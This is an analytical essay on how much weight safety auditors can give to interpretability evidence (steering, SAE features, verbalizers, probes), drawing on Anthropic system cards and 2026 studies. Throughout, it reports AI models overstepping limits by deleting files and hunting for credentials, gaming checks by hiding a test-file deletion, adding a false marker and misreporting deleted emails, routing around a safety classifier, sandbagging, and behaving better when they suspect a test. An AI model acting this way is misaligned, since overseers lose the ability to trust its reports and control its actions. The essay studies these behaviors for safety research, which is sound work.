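| Destructive actions | Emotion and persona vectors | Steering along these vectors |
| Breaking rules to finish a task | SAE features, verbalizer | Steering along SAE features |
| Concealing a violation | SAE features, verbalizer | None |
| Suspecting a test | Verbalizer, contrastive probe | Inhibiting three contrastive vectors |
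| Reasoning about a grader | Verbalizer, SAE features | None |

### Where steering and ordinary activity agreed

For destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the readings and steering results agreed. Researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done damage, cut the transcripts off just before the damage, and had the model continue many times under steering. Steering toward calm, positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do damage more often. Steering toward frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering toward personas such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

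The researchers then compared turns before a destructive action in unsteered runs with turns in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think and did no harm. Before destructive actions, average activity was higher along the positive emotion directions and lower along the negative emotion and persona directions. The researchers had picked these directions from a large panel by their effects under steering, so the selection did not guarantee that the readings would match those effects.

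The match may not be specific to destructive actions. All the comparison turns led to deliberation, so the same difference in activity might precede any immediate action, harmful or not. A comparison with harmless actions taken without deliberation would settle this. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while the others push it to stop and think.

The agreement also doesn't establish that something like an emotion is the cause. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may instead represent its situation, such as whether it has a clear path to its goal. Emotion vectors would pick this up because people describe situations in emotional language. Suppose later layers read only a situation direction $s$, and an emotion vector $e$ makes an angle $\theta$ with it, where both vectors have length 1. Adding $\alpha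 e$ moves the activation by $\alpha \cos\theta$ along $s$, so steering with $e$ works if the angle is well below 90 degrees. In ordinary runs, $e$ also tends to be active when $s$ is, so it would pass both the reading and steering tests even though it is only a proxy for $s$.

Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism a character trait, yet their vectors had the same effect. Elsewhere, activity along a "desperation" vector rose before the model gamed a task's scoring, although negative emotions were associated with less destruction. The situational account can explain both results, but it could explain almost any result by naming a suitable situation. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the episodes of concealment. If emotion activity did not change during them, a monitor based on emotions could miss concealment, though this result would not show what caused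 the concealment.

### Why amplifying a rule-breaking feature can stop the rule-breaking

More confusingly, strongly amplifying an SAE feature that was active while the model broke rules often suppressed the rule-breaking. In the main example, the model kept searching for login credentials that it had not received, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Both amplifying and weakening this feature made the search less common.

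The model's replies differed, however. With the feature weakened, the model went about its task in ordinary ways and never considered the search, but with the feature amplified, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common and only stronger amplification suppressed it.

Anthropic explains these results by saying that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. A small increase in the feature's activity makes the model more likely to consider the action, and so to take it, while a large increase triggers a refusal. If $c$ is the probability that the model considers the action and $r$ is the probability that it then refuses, the action occurs with probability $c(1 - r)$. Some invented numbers show how steering could first raise this probability and then lower it.

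| Change to the feature | Considers the action, $c$ | Then refuses, $r$ | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Amplified moderately | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Amplified strongly | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The formula may also explain why amplification never increased the credential search. The model was already searching, so $c$ was presumably close to 1, and amplification could only add refusals.

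A researcher who tested only one strength could conclude either that the feature promotes rule-breaking or that it prevents it, depending on the strength. Comparing strong amplification with weakening would show no effect, since the last column is 0.10 in both rows. The published emotion results also compare two steering conditions (the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering), so a similar pattern could be missed in them.

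As further evidence for the dual role, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity is only 0.13 for the top three, so each accounts for less than 2 percent of the feature's squared length. Vectors for such closely related emotions probably also resemble each other, so the ten matches are probably not independent evidence.

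The steering method may also explain the result. The researchers added the vector at every token, including those in the user's request and the model's own earlier text. Later layers may therefore have processed the whole conversation as dangerous, and models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. If so, the feature is mainly a detector, like the features in Gemma 2 that recognize a word without helping to produce it. However, weakening the feature also reduced the search, so the model seems to need it for more than detection. Steering only at the tokens where the model chooses its next step would help decide between the two explanations.

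Strong steering can also create off-distribution states. General disruption is an unlikely explanation here, because the replies stayed coherent and the refusals named the danger. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would have been a useful check, but the published results for this feature don't include one.

The researchers also studied post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found no clear correlation between the change in a feature's activity during this stage and its effect under steering, and the effect itself often changed. A simple text search of the training data was sometimes more informative, because it found examples where training had rewarded closely related behavior.

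### Measuring whether the model suspects a test

An audit is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves better than usual. Anthropic calls this evaluation awareness verbalized when the model writes that it may be in a test, and latent when its activations suggest it thinks so. The researchers looked for both kinds in automated behavioral audits, where another AI model puts the target through test scenarios. They removed transcripts in which the scenario description or the target's instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then ran the verbalizer on the token just before each of the target's replies.

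Of the remaining turns, 83.0 percent showed no awareness, 9.4 percent were ambiguous, and 7.6 percent showed awareness, which the model mostly did not verbalize. About three in ten conversations contained some unverbalized awareness. The researchers found latent awareness in only seven of roughly 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work at Anthropic. But routine coding is much less dramatic than most audit scenarios, and they note that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations.

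Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this use of verbalizers on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one. On six evaluations, it rose when they steered toward awareness and fell when they steered away. These results suggest that the measure moves in the right direction, but they don't show how closely its values match the true level of awareness. On a test that gives the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, fewer transcripts showed awareness in the verbalizer's output than in the model's own text, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

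The Mythos Preview audit also used a contrastive probe, the mean difference in activations between prompts that present a situation as a test and matched prompts that don't. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer-based judgments. One possible reason is that it was derived from explicit mentions of testing, which the researchers had tried to remove from the audit transcripts. A probe that detects such mentions may not detect a suspicion of testing that arises without them.

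Anthropic has more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged and presents four of them. For the probe, "flagged" meant only that its activity was in the top 5 percent. Even if the two methods were unrelated, the probe would flag about 5 percent of the turns flagged with the verbalizer, so both methods would flag around 38 in every 10,000 audit turns. A few selected examples therefore add little evidence, and a count of jointly flagged turns well above that level would be much better.

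### Inhibiting evaluation awareness

To find out whether awareness affects behavior, the researchers subtracted contrastive vectors at all layers of an earlier version of the model. They used one vector for recognizing a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. Control vectors came from neutral pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

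Inhibiting the three vectors reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misaligned behavior, though the rate stayed below that of unsteered Opus 4.6. Cooperation with users' attempts at misuse increased the most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Inhibition had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The vectors varied in effectiveness, and some, like the controls, had modest or non-significant effects when results were broken down by type of behavior.

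The increase in misuse may mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so audits understate how often it would help with misuse in deployment. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case suspicion would also protect against real attempts. Anthropic had raised both possibilities about a similar result for Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and thinks the second should not be hard to test.

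Some evidence already counts against the idea that the model regularly relies on suspicion of a test to recognize misuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the verbalizer on real conversations with Claude, including some that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and found little awareness of being tested. If the model did rely on such suspicion, they should have found more. But they sampled only 50 tokens per transcript, so they could have missed it.

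The vectors may also represent a more general wariness, in which case subtracting them would make the model more compliant whether or not it suspected a test. Control vectors derived from sentences about trains do not rule this out. Subtracting a vector for distrust of the user, at equal strength, would be a stricter control.

It is also unclear how much latent awareness the inhibition removes. In thezvi's account of the Opus 4.6 audit, steering reduced verbalized awareness but affected unverbalized awareness less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalyzed transcripts from that audit and found that both kinds fell steadily as steering strength increased on the three evaluations with enough awareness to measure. The Mythos Preview inhibition experiment used an earlier version of the model and slightly different scenarios from the main behavioral audit, so one can't combine its results with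 the 7.6 percent figure to estimate how much awareness improved the audit scores.

### Apparent reasoning about a grader

The verbalizer sometimes gave a different impression from the SAE features. In one session, a safety classifier blocked part of a script and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by interpreting the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not as evidence that it thought this was wrong or had bad intent.

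The disagreement is harder to resolve in two training episodes where the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader that the model itself never mentioned. In the first, the model used a forbidden method and added a marker to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions called the marker a trick to fool a checker. In the second, the model had instructions not to modify test files, but it deleted one without reporting it. Descriptions at about 10 percent of the tokens mentioned grading. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking a rule was active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader.

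Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer in the second case because it mentioned grading at so many tokens. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature, which is plausible because an SAE can show only concepts it has learned. But the prompt in that episode stated that most of the reward would come from making failing tests pass, so the activations may have carried information about grading because the prompt did. Repetition across tokens does not show that the model used this information, and the researchers did not test whether the apparent awareness of grading affected its behavior.

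Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such a test on Opus 4.6, in a toy setting. They asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. At one token of the system prompt, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then steered at that token along

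$$R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit replaced only the language of reward, so the vector was not simply promoting odd numbers by name. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behavior, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can pick up reasoning about rewards that affects the output, but the Mythos Preview episodes would need a separate test.

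### Later system cards

Anthropic again used both kinds of evidence for its next model of this class. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, like the one for Opus 4.6 (2026), includes experiments on inhibiting evaluation awareness. It adds a causal test of grader awareness, in which steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment.

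Steering is less prominent in the two cards that followed. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has one short section on the model's internals and no separate section on steering or inhibition. For Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used a verbalizer to review transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. It looked for places where the activations suggested something the model had not written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The section on these analyses reports no steering.

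This procedure relies heavily on one family of models, because a verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another Anthropic audit, raises the concern that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions. Checks that don't depend on a Claude model are therefore especially useful.

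Such a check was possible in one of the September cases. The model reported the results of test runs in a chat where it had no tools for running code, so anyone can confirm from the transcript that no test took place. The further claim that the model represented the results as invented comes from the verbalizer's descriptions.

Other findings need an intervention to test them. In some transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it. If the later reasoning made no difference, replacing it with an argument against the action should not change what the model does, but altering the early activations that supposedly hold the decision should.

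## What weight each kind of evidence should carry in a safety audit

Auditors use evidence about a model's internals to raise an alarm, explain a behavior or declare it safe. The kind of result that justifies an alarm can be nearly worthless as proof that the model is safe.

A monitor needs a signal that accompanies unsafe behavior much more often than safe behavior on the kind of text it will read. The model itself doesn't have to use that signal, so those who match the evidence to the claim are right that a failed steering experiment doesn't disqualify a probe as a monitor. An explanation of the model's behavior does need an intervention. For example, saying that a model deleted a file because it thought nobody was checking implies that it would have acted differently without that thought. An explanation also needs observations from ordinary runs, since an intervention can succeed through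 a pathway that the model never uses in those runs.

Declaring a model safe is harder, because the claim covers inputs nobody has tried and asserts that something is absent. In principle, the best argument here is for weight analysis, since the weights are the same on every input. But the parameter decomposition described earlier covered a model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models that companies audit. In practice, auditors mostly rely on having looked for problems and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often their methods find problems that exist.

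### What a flag and a follow-up test are worth

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 100 conversations. A probe flags 60 percent of these unsafe conversations and 2 percent of the safe ones. The auditor reruns each flagged conversation with a suspected direction suppressed, and counts the steering test as positive if the model's answer changes substantially. This happens in 70 percent of the flagged unsafe conversations and 10 percent of the flagged safe ones.

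Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by one ratio for each result. After a flag and a positive steering test, the odds that a conversation is unsafe are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.60}{0.02} \times \frac{0.70}{0.10} \approx 2.1,$$

or a chance of 68 percent. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 conversations.

| Result | Unsafe | Safe | Chance that the conversation is unsafe |
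|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 40 | 9,702 | 0.4% |
| Flag | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Flag, steering positive | 42 | 20 | 68% |
| Flag, steering null | 18 | 178 | 9% |
| Flag, steering null, effect often hidden by redundancy | 42 | 178 | 19% |

A null steering test lowers the chance that a conversation is unsafe from 23 to 9 percent, which is still nine times the starting rate. The last row assumes that other components compensate in 70 percent of unsafe conversations, so the steering test is positive in only 30 percent. A null result then barely changes the auditor's estimate. A positive result is also weaker evidence, because 18 unsafe and 20 safe conversations test positive, which makes the chance 48 percent.

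The calculation assumes that the probe and the steering test are independent once we know whether a conversation is safe. This is often false if both use the same direction. A probe that reacts to role-play will flag harmless role-play, and suppressing its direction may well change those replies too. If the steering test were positive in half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, a flag and a positive test would mean a 30 percent chance of deception, not 68 percent. A follow-up test therefore adds the most information when it is likely to fail for different reasons than the probe.

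### Detection rates in working agents

Real detection rates can be much less favorable than the invented ones. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, on 477 everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each job included a pressure that made an honest report inconvenient, such as a corrupted file or a message from someone in authority. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with records of their actions and rated about 25 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's. In one run, Gemini used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported deleting all the eligible threads.

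The researchers then replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on real Gemini runs, but its detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed.

| False alarms allowed per turn | Runs with a false claim caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
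| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

There were only 37 runs with a false claim and 39 with any deception, so these percentages are rough. The false-alarm limit also applies to each turn, while the detection rate applies to a whole run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent between turns, a limit of 2 percent per turn would flag $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28 percent, of honest runs. If 1 run in 100 were deceptive, a run flagged for a false claim would then have a 2 percent chance of being deceptive. If 1 in 4 were, the chance would be 41 percent. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the share of honest runs flagged may be lower.

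These probes read GLM's activations, not those of Gemini, the agent that wrote the reports. Steering GLM along a probe's direction therefore could not change what Gemini had done, but the probe may still be useful for monitoring Gemini.

### Steering as a test for bias

Steering can also reveal a dependence that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a bank must show that a credit-scoring model ignores gender. The usual test changes "male" to "female" in each application and compares the results. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead left gender out of the text and changed the activations $h$ along a gender direction $v$:

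$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ removes any gender signal already present. $\lambda$ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and the slope of the model's output against $\lambda$ measures how much the output depends on gender.

In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the gender word lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points for women relative to men, but the slope under steering was −5.1 points. The two numbers are not on quite the same scale, so the researchers ran another test on the input, comparing applications with first names given almost only to girls and applications with first names given almost only to boys. The difference was −4.3 points, which suggests that steering had correctly indicated a bias that the standard test, changing the word, understated.

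The evidence on race is weaker. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had to decide whether to convict a defendant on the basis of a single remark. Steering toward the concept "black" gave a slope of 19.7 points in the conviction rate, whereas stating that the defendant was black lowered the rate by 14.7 points relative to white defendants. The steering vector came from texts in two dialects, so it may have carried other differences between them, such as formality. A vector built from texts about racial identity gave a slope of only 4.6 points. In the credit task, an ordinary input test confirmed the steering result, but here the input test and steering show bias in opposite directions.

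### Steering a model that knows it is being tested

Auditors also steer models to find out how they would behave unobserved, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Tim Hua and colleagues tested this method on a model whose unobserved behavior was already known, in work presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model toward deployment reduced its use of type hints, even when the prompt still indicated that it was being evaluated.

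Donnelly and colleagues built their own, broader test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then steered the model along a direction constructed with Hua and colleagues' method, and compared the effect with that of a system prompt.

| Share of answers with § | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
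|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| Steered toward evaluation | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Steered toward deployment | 0.2% | 90.6% |
| Told that it is not an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Steering worked in both directions, but it hardly affected MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the format itself suggests a test. An auditor who assumed that steering had switched off test awareness would have been wrong about nine in ten answers.

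The same direction was no better than chance as a detector. Its median AUC for predicting the § symbol was 0.485 across four sets of prompts, even at the position where probes generally did best. The best of ten probes reached 0.661. This reverses the more familiar gap, in which a good detector steers badly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe AUCs above 0.7 in all the models it covers, but those probes had to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, which doesn't require the model to have recognized each one. The § symbol is also a limited test of a detector, because it mostly follows test-like question formats and its link with suspicions about the intent behind a request is slightly negative. A detector for such suspicions could fail to predict the symbol and still be useful.

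A positive steering result can also mislead. If suppressing test awareness makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, it does not necessarily follow that the model had refused because it suspected a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They found neurons whose activity changes when the model writes that it may be in a test, and fixed that activity at its average over the rest of the model's reasoning. The model stopped mentioning tests and refused less often.

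The missing remarks could not explain the whole drop. On questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for random neurons. The researchers then repeated the intervention without letting it change the output along the model's refusal direction $\hat{r}$. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, they applied only

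$$\Delta - (\hat{r} \cdot \Delta)\,\hat{r}.$$

Remarks about tests stayed rare, but many of the refusals came back. By this comparison, about half of the original drop in refusals (48 to 57 percent) came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The missing remarks accounted for at most 4 to 10 percent of the drop, and weaker unspoken awareness accounted for no more than the remaining 39 to 47 percent.

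Random vectors do not control for a steering direction's overlap with refusal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B along an evaluation direction raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while random vectors of matched strength lowered it by 2.5 points. The control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but an evaluation direction may overlap with refusal where a random one does not. The same doubt applies to the increase in misuse after Anthropic inhibited test awareness in Mythos Preview. Repeating that experiment with the refusal component held fixed would show how much of the increase remains.

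Null results from steering are easy to misread. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on purpose on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Their probe distinguished testing from deployment with an AUC of 0.816, but steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. An auditor who had only the steering result might have concluded that the model didn't have the knowledge. Steering with SAE features recovered up to 25 percent, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent.

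### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Donnelly and colleagues could check their results because they had planted the behavior themselves. Auditing games use the same idea to test whole audits. One team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but a game with four teams and one model is too small to show much about which evidence to trust.

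*AuditBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

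| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Openings the model must use for its reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. But each came with a second model that wrote varied prompts for the investigator. Without that help, they scored about 35 percent, no better than ordinary chat. The benchmark therefore shows that good prompting works better than today's white-box tools for this investigator. It is weaker evidence about how much information the internals hold.

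Steering toward honesty did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing those faults. SAE features worked better as leads. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they pointed to AI governance, so the investigator asked about specific policies. It found the behavior in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the features, although it found the behavior in 15 with two of the black-box tools. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on test cases, but the investigator never asked the right questions.

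How the developers trained the target model mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3 percent for models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2 percent for models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. White-box tools beat ordinary chat by 6.7 points in the easier group, but did worse than ordinary chat, on average, for models with the stronger training.

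White-box tools should matter most when a model's own explanations are unreliable. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models trained to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

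Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the decision on a new input $X$. For the best possible investigator,

$$\text{accuracy with } W - \text{accuracy without } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information about $Y$ that $W$ adds to everything else. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is close to zero and even a perfect tool is useless. The experiments agreed. With correct explanations, asking the model did as well as any tool or better. With missing or false ones, gradient methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which reads a middle layer through the model's own unembedding) gave no reliable benefit.

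Gradients predict the effect of a small intervention without making one, so an auditor can learn something from an ordinary run about what a network's output depends on. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, which supports the interventionists' main point that information in a network is a poor guide to what its output depends on.

The models in *Pando* may not be a fair test of every tool, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule. In a separate set of 19 models, the success of the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. These are only correlations, but they suggest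 that some tools fail on planted behaviors because the planting damaged the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether tools that succeed on planted behaviors would help with behaviors that arise on their own.

### When an audit finds nothing

A safety claim usually rests on an audit that found nothing, and the success rates from *AuditBench* suggest how much evidence that result provides. Suppose, as another invented case, that one model in ten has a hidden behavior and that audits never flag a clean model. If an audit finds 58 percent of hidden behaviors, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10 to 4.5 percent. If it finds 22 percent, the chance falls only to 8 percent. Real audits also flag clean models, and *AuditBench* can't measure how often, because every model in it has a planted behavior.

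Adding methods that fail for different reasons helps more than repeating a weak audit, since a behavior that escapes one round of questions will probably escape similar ones. Probes can miss a behavior that nobody thought to label, steering can miss one with a backup mechanism, and prompting can miss one that depends on a rare trigger. Auditors can estimate how much each method misses by using several training methods to plant behaviors in copies of the audited model, then counting how many each audit method finds. Training a model against a detector can weaken that detector, because the model may learn to avoid producing the signal while keeping the behavior.

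Even then, the evidence supports a limited claim, such as that the methods would probably have found a behavior of a certain kind and strength. Claiming that a model will stay safe in new conditions requires knowing why it behaves safely, which takes what Vansh Gupta and colleagues call causal-mechanistic evidence.

### Precaution and rigor

In *Position*, Vansh Gupta and colleagues argue that behavioral evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reports. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as settled. They are responding to the objection that it is reckless to wait for strong evidence if missing a real threat would do far more harm than a false alarm. People have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

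The first invented example shows why this reply is mostly right. Suppose that stopping a safe conversation costs $c$ and letting an unsafe one continue costs $L$. If $p$ is the chance that the conversation is unsafe, stopping it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{L}.$$

After a flag alone, this holds if $L$ is more than 3.3 times $c$. After a flag and a null steering test, it holds if $L$ is more than about ten times $c$, which is plausible for a serious harm. The calculation doesn't depend on why the probe fired, so an auditor can act on a correlation without a theory of the mechanism.

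The cost $c$ depends on the response. It is lower for having someone read a transcript than for withdrawing a model from thousands of users. In the example there are also more than three false alarms for every real case, and people who review many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

The explanation matters once someone tries to repair the model. If auditors report that a "deception direction" caused the lies, engineers may remove the direction and think the problem is solved. In the experiment on Gemma 2 9B described earlier, removing features linked to a truth probe changed many answers but made the model less accurate. Reporting instead that the probe fired on 60 percent of known lies and 2 percent of honest replies would justify the same precautions, and the engineers would keep looking for the cause.
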